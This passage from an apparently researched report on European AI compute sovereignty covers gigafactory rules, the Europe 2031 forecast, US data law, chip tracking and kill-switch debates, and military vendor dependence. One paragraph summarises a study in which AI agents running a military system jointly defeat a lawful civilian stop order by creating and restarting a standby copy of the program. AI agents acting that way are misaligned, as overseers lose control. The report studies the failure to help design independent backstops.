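Every gigafactory must be in an EU country. Each bid needs a coordinator that EU companies or citizens control. The test of control covers veto rights, board seats and commercial or financial ties as well as shares. The coordinator must lead the project, not just handle the paperwork.

The rules are looser for the hosting entity, the company that runs the site. It must be established in an EU country, and a European subsidiary of an American company meets that condition. The specifications also require staff of the hosting entity or the coordinator to perform critical work such as system administration inside the EU, and evaluators award points for protection against foreign law. Such a subsidiary might therefore score badly, but the eligibility rule alone would not exclude it.

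Other members of a consortium can come from any OECD country or any country that has signed Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. Nscale, the British company that planned to rent chips to Tencent in Indonesia, has joined Nokia, Telia, Verda and Skeleton in a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Nscale could not serve as coordinator while its owners are outside the EU.

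Once a site is running, a public body made up of the Commission and the countries that fund it must approve certain decisions in advance, including a change of ultimate ownership, the removal of critical assets from the EU, and contracts with foreign customers that raise security concerns. An American company therefore could not buy a successful gigafactory without the public body's consent.

Under the largest exception, hyperscalers may rent capacity as "anchor customers" and run their own services on it. Those services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions, although the site must still screen who uses them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to make such large sites profitable probably include the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Data centre operators in Europe already tend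 to lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts recoup the investment faster. Bidders must explain how they will widen their customer base over time, but a consortium that sells a tenth or a fifth of its capacity to public bodies still needs customers for the rest when the site opens.

An American tenant is still less of a risk than an American owner. If Washington ordered a hyperscaler to stop serving Europeans from a gigafactory, the consortium would lose rent but keep the accelerators, and could offer them to other customers. But a site that depended on one tenant for half its income might run out of money before it found a replacement, unless governments bought the spare capacity.

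### The foreign layers in Jupiter and Rhea1

The EU's most powerful AI computer is European-owned but relies on foreign chips. Jupiter, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. A German public institution operates it, and the French company Eviden built it with the German firm ParTec. Its computing power for AI comes from about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which the Joint Undertaking rates at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States, and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

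Jupiter's designers also planned a smaller section for general scientific work, using Rhea1, a processor designed by the French company SiPearl. Rhea1 is a central processor, which runs ordinary programs, so it does not replace Nvidia's accelerators. SiPearl licensed the processor cores from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner. TSMC manufactures the chip, so a disaster in Taiwan would stop the supply of Rhea1 as well as Nvidia's chips.

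A European accelerator made by TSMC would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but a powerful one would still fall under the foreign direct product rule. The EU would need its own advanced fabs to avoid depending on Taiwan, which is one aim behind the revision of its Chips Act. Those fabs would need to use non-American tools to avoid the rule.

The gigafactory call sets much stricter expectations for software than for chips. Bidders should have a European-controlled software stack running within four years of opening, whereas they may "consider" European chips for the second phase. One group, ÆTHER, does plan to use processors from SiPearl and the Dutch company Axelera, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026).

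The scoring gives little weight to the supply of accelerators. Supply-chain security earns up to 8 of the 100 technical points, and the technical score makes up 40% of the overall quality score, so it is worth

8 × 0.40 = 3.2 points out of 100.

Bidders can earn some of those points with letters of intent from chip suppliers. BTW Media notes that such letters contain no order, price or delivery date, and that seven projects would be competing with the rest of the world for the newest parts. It also defends the programme, arguing that control of the land, grid connection, operations and data has value even if the chips come from abroad. That seems right for a service that has to keep running during a dispute, but such control does not help when the chips need replacing. The public payments last five years, longer than the 3.9 years a leading chip typically stays useful for frontier training.

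### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031, a scenario published by eight authors in June 2026, follows a Europe that fails to secure computing capacity and ends up dependent on the United States and China. In one episode, the US government rations Europe's access to compute, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The scenario puts Europe's share of world compute at 5% and America's at 80%, which leaves Europe "little leverage" to demand access to the best models.

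The accompanying Europe 2031 forecast has the world total growing from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031. Growth slows mainly because chipmakers cannot get enough EUV lithography machines. As a check, Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031 and could in theory have produced chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts since 2026. If half of that capacity went to AI, it would supply 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast needs.

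For Europe, the authors listed existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. The list adds up to about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, of which France has 37%. "Europe" here means the continent, including Norway and the United Kingdom. Its share rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028 and then falls back:

21 ÷ 370 ≈ 5.7%.

Europe's capacity grows tenfold in this forecast, yet its share hardly changes because everybody else is building too.

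The forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced and that European policy will stay about as ambitious as it is now. It could be too high, because many announced data centres never open, or too low, because companies may not yet have announced some projects that they will finish in 2030 or 2031. The paper acknowledges both problems and expects them to partly cancel out. They probably do not cancel out evenly over time, because a list of public announcements is most complete for the next two or three years. Part of the decline after 2028 may therefore reflect projects that nobody has announced yet.

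The proposed alternative is for Europe to reach a 15% share by 2031, and eventually a share close to its quarter of the world economy. The 2031 target requires 55 gigawatts, about 34 gigawatts more than the default forecast. The seven gigafactories at their minimum size would provide 0.93 gigawatts, less than 3% of the difference. They cost €30 billion for roughly 1 gigawatt, so another 34 gigawatts at the same price would cost around €1 trillion.

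No European government has proposed spending anything like that, which explains the interest in American capital. According to AI World, Europe 2031 recommends partnerships with American compute providers, faster permits and special economic zones. The forecast assumes that Europe would attract more investment from US AI companies and use its place in the supply chain, above all ASML's lithography machines, to obtain more American chips for its own projects. The world total would stay the same, because chip suppliers already sell nearly everything they can make. About nine of Europe's ten additional percentage points would come from the American share. The US government would have to allow this, and could refuse at any time by withholding licences.

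### How hosted compute might deter a cut-off

The forecast's argument that a large share of compute deters a cut-off works best if Europe owns the machines and can run other models on them. But under the 15% plan, American companies would own much of the extra capacity and Europe would only host it, so the deterrent would have to work differently.

If American companies owned the data centres, Europe's influence would come from what those companies stood to lose. Nine per cent of 370 gigawatts is 33 gigawatts, which at the gigafactories' cost is also about €1 trillion of equipment and buildings. The owners could not easily replace it elsewhere while chips were scarce. Like the American companies in Abu Dhabi, they would have a reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off, but with far more money at stake.

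China's experience counts against the idea that a large share of world compute deters restrictions. By the forecast's own measure, China has about 11%, twice Europe's share, yet the United States restricts it more than almost any other country. The comparison with an ally is imperfect, because Washington treats China as a rival and wants to limit its computing capacity, but it suggests that a country's relationship with the United States matters more than its share. The forecast also gives no reason why 15% would deter a cut-off when 8% would not.

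The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows another weakness, which is that deterrence works only on officials who consider how Europe will react. In June, the officials involved were dealing with a domestic dispute. A trillion euros of American property in Europe might have made them more careful or shortened the 18 days, but only if someone had thought about Europe before sending the letter.

Europe would also have to be willing to use its leverage. Seizing data centres would break its own property rules and frighten other investors, and shutting them down would hurt the European hospitals and companies that used them. It could more plausibly threaten to exclude the owners from public contracts, delay their permits or restrict exports of lithography machines. The first two threats would work mainly on companies that still wanted to expand in Europe. Most of the additional capacity would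 not exist until 2030 or 2031 and could not protect anyone before then.

### The critics' case

Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objects to the bargain itself, which in her reading would have Europe give up sovereignty, climate goals and labour laws in exchange for access to frontier models. She argues that the scenario rests on a hidden chain of uncertain assumptions. She distinguishes between the mistake of dismissing a dangerous scenario that turns out to be real and that of committing to one that does not. Europe 2031 dramatises the first mistake but, she argues, never deals with the second.

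A simple calculation shows why the omission matters. Let *p* be the probability that the scenario's view of AI is right, *L* the loss that the build-out would then prevent, and *C* the public cost that Europe would waste if the view is wrong. The build-out is worth it when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is €1 trillion and *C* is €100 billion. Then Europe should build if *p* is above about 9%. If the new data centres would prevent only half the loss, because Washington could still cut off access to the models, the threshold rises to about 17%. Someone who takes rapid AI progress seriously might think *p* exceeds either threshold, and progress in 2026 has made that view easier to defend. But a government needs an estimate of *C* before it can decide, and Kaltheuner finds that estimate missing.

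American ownership strengthens the case for the proposal, because American shareholders would lose most of the money invested in the buildings and chips if demand fell short. Europeans would mainly be left with the cost of the grid connections and substantial environmental effects. Another 34 gigawatts running at full load all year would use about 300 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than a tenth of what the EU consumes now. Building in regions with hydropower, nuclear or solar energy, as the forecast favours, would limit the emissions but would not provide extra power for everyone else.

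*Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* makes the milder criticism that the scenario's story is somewhat arbitrary, although its premises can't be shown to be false. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, describe their work as "disciplined imagination, not a prediction". This is a fair defence of the plot but a weaker one of the policy, because Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) calls for "the most ambitious political agenda in the history of post-war Europe". A merely plausible story can justify contingency plans, research and perhaps a reserve of inference chips, but a programme on that scale needs evidence that the story is likely.

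### American law inside a European building

The best-known American law in this debate is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. At the time, the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails that it stored in Dublin. The Act settled the matter by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

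Investigators need a legal order for particular data on a provider's servers, and for the contents of messages this generally means a warrant from a judge. The provider can ask the court to cancel an order that would force it to break foreign law, but the Act creates a special procedure for this only where the foreign country has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed one, while the EU began negotiations in 2019. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on a judge's general willingness to respect foreign law. EU data protection law does not recognise a foreign court's order for personal data unless an international agreement supports it, so the provider may have to disobey either the US order or EU law.

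At a French Senate inquiry in June 2025, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, and added that it had never happened. His testimony is good evidence about the law, because he had a commercial reason to say yes, but it doesn't show that such transfers are common. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* also warns that data in an "EU data region" are not fully shielded from foreign access, citing health records and military procurement as cases where this matters.

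Encryption solves part of the problem. If a hospital encrypts its stored files and keeps the key, a cloud company can hand over only unreadable data. But an AI model has to process readable text. Some accelerators, including the H100, can keep data encrypted outside the chip while they work, so the cloud operator cannot see it. The hospital then has to trust the chip's built-in keys and software, which come from Nvidia.

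The CLOUD Act concerns copies of data and doesn't let anyone switch off a service. The US government can use export controls to do that, as it did in June 2026, or sanctions. In February 2025 it imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who afterwards lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself.

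European ownership reduces this exposure but may not remove it. When the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, EU law forbade European companies to comply with them. Total, the French oil company, left Iran anyway, because it could not afford to lose its American business and financing. A gigafactory operator with American customers, lenders or sister companies might make the same choice. The following comparison therefore assumes that a gigafactory's operator has little business in the United States:

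| US order | Gigafactory with an EU-controlled operator | American-owned data centre in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a customer's data | Difficult to enforce | The owner must comply or win in court |
| Stop serving a customer | Difficult to enforce | The owner must comply or win in court |
| Withdraw a closed American model | The model becomes unavailable | The model becomes unavailable |
| Stop deliveries of accelerators | Installed chips keep working but age | Installed chips keep working but age |

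European control of the operator affects the first two orders but not the last two. The American-owned centre may even get new chips more easily if Washington favours American buyers in Europe, as it already has in Southeast Asia.

### What a contractual guarantee could bind

In April 2025, Microsoft said it would commit in its contracts with European governments to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to continue operations if it lost in court. In return for land and grid connections, a host government could ask an American company for similar terms, as well as a fixed share of capacity, advance notice of any suspension and heavy financial penalties.

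None of this releases the company from American law. A penalty clause only compensates the customer afterwards, possibly years later, which is little use to a hospital that needs the service now. The company might also escape the penalty by arguing that the order made performance impossible, so the contract would have to rule out that defence explicitly. A promise to sue is more useful, because a judge can suspend an order while the case continues. But the government withdrew the June order before the customer's lawsuit could settle anything.

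Only the US government can promise not to issue such orders. An agreement between governments could require consultation and a notice period before any suspension, which might have prevented the confusion in June. The president could make it quickly as an executive agreement, but a later president could abandon it almost as quickly. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to undo, although Congress could still override it in American law with a later statute. If the US broke either kind of agreement, the EU could only retaliate, so the guarantee would be about as strong as Europe's ability to hurt American interests.

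Terms that take effect inside Europe are more dependable. A government could require that a European-owned company operate the American hardware with its own staff and hold all the passwords. France already applies a version of this rule to sensitive public data. Its SecNumCloud certificate limits non-European shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. French companies have set up ventures that run Microsoft's or Google's cloud software under their own control. Such a venture can refuse an order addressed to the American supplier, but it still needs the supplier's updates and would gradually become less secure without them.

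The host could also ask for some of the chips. Suppose an American company builds a 1-gigawatt data centre and, in exchange for the site, transfers a tenth of the accelerators to a European public owner from the start. At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, that tenth would use 100 megawatts and contain about 32,000 GPUs, or 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than the minimum for a completed medium-sized gigafactory. The company would give up perhaps €3 billion of equipment, so it would also expect cheap power or fast permits. If relations broke down, Europe would already own those chips and have staff who knew how to run them.

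Governments would then need to decide which work runs on which machines. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort public services into four levels of sovereignty by risk. A transport ministry summarising public consultations could reasonably use the American part of the site, provided it had a tested plan for moving elsewhere. Defence planning and health records belong on the European-owned and European-operated machines, running a model whose weights the government already holds.

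## The dispute over hidden controls in Nvidia's H20 chip

A European public body that owned its accelerators could ignore an American order addressed to another operator, but it would still have to trust the chips. Nvidia designs them and writes the software that starts them. If the company, or a government with power over it, could track a chip or switch it off after the sale, the chip's owner would not fully control it. In the summer of 2025, China's government raised this suspicion about the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China.

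### The summons and its cost to Chinese buyers

The Trump administration blocked the H20 anyway in April 2025, then let sales resume in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. Nvidia replied that its chips had none.

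The regulator published little evidence. According to Xinhua (2025), it cited unnamed American experts who considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature, and American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to include tracking. Neither point shows that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. If Nvidia's chips already reported their location, lawmakers would have had less reason to demand tracking. Beijing also had a commercial motive, because companies that avoided the H20 might buy from Huawei instead.

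Outsiders cannot confirm Nvidia's denial either. The H20 shares its basic design with the H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia keeps much of the H20's internal software closed. A buyer can monitor the chip's outgoing network traffic, but that will not reveal a function that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal.

In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of them in China. Suppose the number was 500,000. The H20's rated 8-bit speed is about 15% of the H100's, so those chips would have supplied

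500,000 × 0.15 = 75,000 H100-equivalents,

less than 3% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies have obtained by all routes. The loss for inference was much greater than that suggests, because memory speed matters most there and the H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than an H100 does.

A hidden switch would have given the US government power over chips already in China. The government could already stop deliveries by requiring a licence, as it had done in April.

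### American and Chinese conditions on the H200

In January 2026 the United States eased its export rules for a far stronger chip, the H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a processing score of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but Blackwell chips such as the B200 do not.

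TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new route covers only exports from the United States. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, where the importer pays a 25% duty and an independent American laboratory tests a sample of each batch. The seller must also certify that exports to China will not delay American orders. China's total may not exceed half the number of the same product that American customers have received, so the ceiling on H200s would stop rising once Americans bought only newer chips.

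Some conditions continue after delivery. The seller has to list the Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely. A cloud company that buys the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to a customer not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. American officials would struggle to check this inside China, but they could refuse the company's next application.

Before the buyer receives the chips, they pass through the United States, where a laboratory checks what they can do. There is no evidence that anyone alters them, but the detour was unlikely to reassure a government that already suspected backdoors.

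China also set limits, reportedly telling state-funded data centres in late 2025 to use only domestic AI chips. Its customs officers reportedly turned H200s away in mid-January, but by the end of the month the government had allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy them, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Beijing seems to have kept foreign chips out of sensitive places because of the risk of hidden controls, but accepted them where companies needed computing capacity. It would probably have been stricter if it had had firm evidence of a shut-off function. In early December 2026 Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

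### How a vendor can keep power over a chip it has sold

Nvidia already has some influence over its customers' chips through ordinary, documented features. The most basic is signed firmware. Firmware is the software that starts a chip and manages functions such as its power supply. Nvidia signs it with a secret key, and the chip runs only versions with a valid signature. This protects the owner from malicious firmware, but it also means the owner cannot fix a firmware fault without Nvidia.

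The driver, which connects the chip to the server's operating system, gives Nvidia less direct power. Owners decide when to install a new version, but those who keep an old one miss security fixes and, eventually, support for new kinds of model. Some optional products also check for a paid licence. For example, Nvidia's software for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines runs more slowly without a licence. A customer can keep the licence server on its own network, but Nvidia still has to renew the licences.

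Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

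A smuggler can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. A slow answer does not prove that anyone has moved the chip, however, because network congestion also causes delays. A skilled attacker might also extract the chip's key and use it to answer from a computer in Singapore.

A remote shut-off could take two forms. With a stop command, the chip would switch itself off after receiving a signed message, so an owner could protect it by disconnecting it from outside networks. With an expiring permit, the chip would stop after a set time unless the vendor renewed its permission. Disconnecting it would not protect it, because the vendor could disable it by not renewing the permit. Researchers have described such permits for AI chips, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions an American lawmaker's 2025 proposal for restrictions on starting a chip.

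| Control | Status in December 2026 | What an owner running the chips offline still loses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | In products | Repairs that only Nvidia can sign |
| Driver and software updates | In products | Fixes and support for new models, unless staff bring updates in on a disk |
| Licence checks | In products, for some optional software | The licensed software once the licence expires |
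| Location verification | Nvidia has developed optional software; Congress is considering a tracking requirement | No computing capacity, but the chips cannot answer a location check |
| Stop command | Researched; Nvidia denies having one | Nothing |
| Expiring permit | Researched; a lawmaker proposed start-up restrictions in 2025 | The whole chip once the permit expires |

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". If that is true, a Chinese company that disconnects its H20s from outside networks can keep using them until they break. The company can still serve customers, because other servers can receive their questions and pass them to the H20s over an internal network.

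### The Chip Security Act

The Chinese regulator's remark about American lawmakers referred to a bill that U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced in May 2025. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

Huizenga (2026) proposed a looser version in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a method of checking that nobody had diverted the chips to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The method could be a location check by signal timing, a periodic inspection of the site, or a regular statement from a trusted company that no chips were missing. The department could vary the method by region and buyer, and could keep a record of where each exported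 chip was and who was using it.

The statement option would be easiest for American companies. Their own statement could be enough if they kept secure control of the chips, whereas a foreign company would first have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable. An American hyperscaler in Johor might therefore submit a signed form while the Malaysian state company next door had to accept inspectors. Richardson and colleagues suggested that data centre operators could keep records and verify compliance for governments, and this provision would give operators that role in law.

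Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nor does it direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. However, it does not ban any of these functions. Within two years the department would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and it could later require some of them, so a foreign buyer could not safely assume that the rules would stay mild.

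In July 2026 the bill was due to join the Senate's annual defence bill along with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that contained all three measures, and a vote could follow that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). One of the other two measures would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

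Congress had not passed the bill by 9 December but seemed likely to. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the bill's sudden progress to hearings about Nvidia's compliance with export law. Lawmakers had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that prosecutors are investigating over smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the bill becomes law in December with the June timetable, the tracking requirement should take effect by the end of 2027. It would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer after that, so it would not cover most of a state's installed chips until they changed hands.

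The industry's public and private positions differ. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that it said could meet some of the bill's requirements, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He is promoting the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, but the software the company announced makes his account believable.

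### Whether tracking would make exports safer

Supporters of the bill argue that the United States has little idea where its most important chips end up. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that engineers have already demonstrated on H100s that signal delay can be used to check a chip's location. Location checks could also benefit honest buyers, because officials who could verify that chips had stayed in Malaysia would have less reason to delay a Malaysian order. The June text also calls for Commerce to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with such mechanisms.

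That request does not require Commerce to relax anything, and a location check would address only part of Washington's concern. It can show that a chip is in Johor, but not whether ByteDance is renting it. A smuggled chip would presumably stop responding to the checks, which would alert BIS but not recover the chip. BIS could refuse the buyer's next order, but that would have little effect on a shell company that makes one large purchase and disappears.

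Opponents of the proposed Chip Security Act worry that it would create a new weakness for attackers to use. *Congress's Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compares the proposal to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which encrypted phone calls but left the American government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip's design, and only one commercial phone ever included it.

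The comparison fits a kill switch better than a location check. An attacker who broke into a location service could learn where a country keeps its accelerators or forge their responses, but one who stole the key to a kill switch could shut them down. If the same key worked on all of Nvidia's chips, one theft could disable most of a bloc's installed accelerators at once. Separate keys for each chip would limit the damage, but someone would have to store the full list of keys.

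The other objection is that tracking would let the United States revoke any buyer's computing capacity. A location check does not switch a chip off, but once every chip had to report regularly, a later administration could withhold firmware repairs or software licences from chips whose location reports it found unsatisfactory. Nobody has done this, but the United States has changed its chip controls often enough since 2022 that buyers have reason to plan for it. The Semiconductor Industry Association fears that such worries will damage trust in American chips.

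For a government with a few civilian data centres at publicly known addresses, an annual inspection is a small burden if it leads to faster licences, but the government should get that benefit in writing first. A permit that expires would be much worse, because the seller's government could then take away the chips already installed, which are the one thing that ownership otherwise protects.

### Armed forces that depend on a foreign vendor

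Tracking is harder for armed forces to accept. If a record in Washington of where a foreign army keeps its accelerators leaked, it would be valuable to that army's enemies, and Iran's video about Stargate UAE showed that data centres can be targets. Chips on a closed military network also could not respond to a public landmark server, so the army would have to let inspectors in or find a company that Commerce trusted to vouch for it. A close ally of the United States might accept this more readily than India or Saudi Arabia.

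The harm a military force would suffer from losing its chips depends on when it needs them. If engineers used AI to design a drone last year, the drone will fly whether or not the data centre still works. A system that sorts reconnaissance images or plans supply routes has to run during the fighting, so a failure of a few hours could be serious.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, meaning the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to change, check the decision and carry it out. An army that had bought all its chips would have legal sovereignty over them, but it could still lack operational sovereignty if only the supplier's engineers knew how to restart the cluster.

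Relying on Nvidia's keys could cause problems as soon as a machine restarts. Before loading sensitive data, the owner's software can ask Nvidia's online services to confirm that a GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. If the army has set its servers to require that confirmation, they may not load the data when the connection is down. Engineers can prepare a local check to use instead. They also need to prepare the programs that distribute work among the chips and report faults to run locally, since some rely on Nvidia's cloud.

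Spare accelerators are easier to plan for. A force with 2,000 of them that loses 5% a year would need

2,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 300

replacements to get through three years without deliveries. At the H100's release price they would cost about $10 million, which is not much for a defence ministry. It would also have to store power supplies, network parts and cooling equipment. Cruzes puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, and many GPU racks now exceed it, so a broken pump can stop machines whose chips are in perfect order.

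Owning hardware does not guarantee control over it, even when no foreign vendor is involved. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a hypothetical military computing system that five AI agents help to run. Civilian leaders have lawfully stopped a dangerous program, but two of the agents restart it without exceeding their permissions. The scheduler classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy, which the original order does not cover. A second agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, then starts the copy.

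No agent in this example can defeat the stop alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can, so checking each agent separately can miss a dangerous combination. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system whose agents follow fixed rules, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often real systems would fail.

Their test for a backup also applies to vendors. The authorities need an independent way to regain control that the same failure cannot disable and that the people or agents running the system cannot block. A second Nvidia cluster in another city protects an army against a missile strike on the first, but not against an American cut-off if both clusters need the same licence renewals or the same visiting engineers. Huawei's accelerators could provide a backup from another vendor, but they are scarce and would make the army depend on China as well.

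European air forces faced a similar problem with the American F-35 fighter in 2025, when rumours spread that it had a kill switch. The Pentagon denied the rumours, but the aircraft still needs American spare parts and software, so the denial left open how long a European air force could keep flying it without American help.

An army can find out how long its data centre would last by disconnecting it from outside networks for a month. During that month, its staff would shut down and restart every machine, replace parts from their own stores, and load a different model, all without calling the vendor. If they could not complete a task, they would learn which keys, software or skills to obtain while the supplier was still willing to provide them.

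## Chip and memory factories in Taiwan and South Korea

An army that has used up its spare accelerators has to buy new ones, and almost every accelerator starts as a wafer in a Taiwanese fab, whoever designed it. Design is easier to own than manufacturing. It takes skilled engineers, often several hundred million dollars, and software mostly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. In *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints*, subrishastry counts these firms among the supply chain's choke points. Google, Amazon and France's SiPearl design processors without owning a fab.

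Far fewer companies can make them. TSMC dominates advanced production, and only Samsung and Intel also make chips of the 2-nanometre class in volume. (A label such as "2-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means a newer generation, but no part of the chip has to measure 2 nanometres.)

### What a leading-edge fab needs

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. One machine deposits a thin film on it, another adds a light-sensitive coating, a lithography machine prints a pattern, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. The whole process takes around a thousand steps and about three months. A fault in one layer can ruin a chip.

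Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese start-up, has to install and calibrate over 200 machines for its first production line, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. Even TSMC buys its machines from other companies. For its Arizona plants, TSMC named Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States, ASML and ASM from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan.

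TSMC (2022) expected its first two Arizona fabs to cost about $40 billion, or $20 billion each. It now plans to spend $265 billion on 12 plants, some of them for packaging, an average of $22 billion each. Its capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026 alone (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). TSMC typically needs about two years to get from groundbreaking to production in Taiwan. Its first Arizona plant took nearly five, with labour problems and rising costs among the early setbacks (TechPowerUp, *News Posts matching #Arizona*).

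A finished fab also needs a steady supply of very pure materials, and few companies make them. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed. This gave Japanese officials the power to slow production at South Korean-owned factories in South Korea, though the factories kept running on stocks and alternative supplies. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

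The hardest thing to buy is experience, which shows up in the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula estimates it. If a chip has area *A* and the process leaves an average of *D* defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*).

AI processors suffer most because they are so large. Suppose a phone chip covers 1 square centimetre and an AI processor 8, a wafer has room for 60 AI processors, and each wafer costs $20,000 to make:

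| Defects per cm² | Phone chip yield | AI processor yield | Working AI processors per wafer | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 | $1,670 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 27 | $740 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 40 | $500 |

A new fab with 0.2 defects per square centimetre could sell phone chips at a tolerable cost, but it would throw away four out of five AI processors if designers could not switch off the faulty parts. Designers save many damaged chips this way. Nvidia, for example, sells H100s with 132 of their 144 processing blocks in use.

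Engineers lower the defect rate by making many wafers, tracing each fault to a machine or process step, and adjusting it. This takes years even for experienced companies. Samsung's 2-nanometre yield had reached 55–60% by November 2025, according to South Korean press reports relayed by TrendForce (2025). The figure is given without a chip size, so it can't be compared directly with the table.

A fab that is learning needs customers who will keep ordering, and a state's own AI demand is too small for this. Suppose a government wanted 200,000 accelerators a year, each with one large processor. At 27 working processors per wafer, it would need

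200,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 7,400 wafers a year,

or about 620 a month. Rapidus plans to make 25,000 a month, so the government's order would fill 2.5% of the fab. Car makers, phone companies or foreign cloud companies would have to buy the rest, and they can already buy from TSMC.

### High-bandwidth memory and the 2026 shortage

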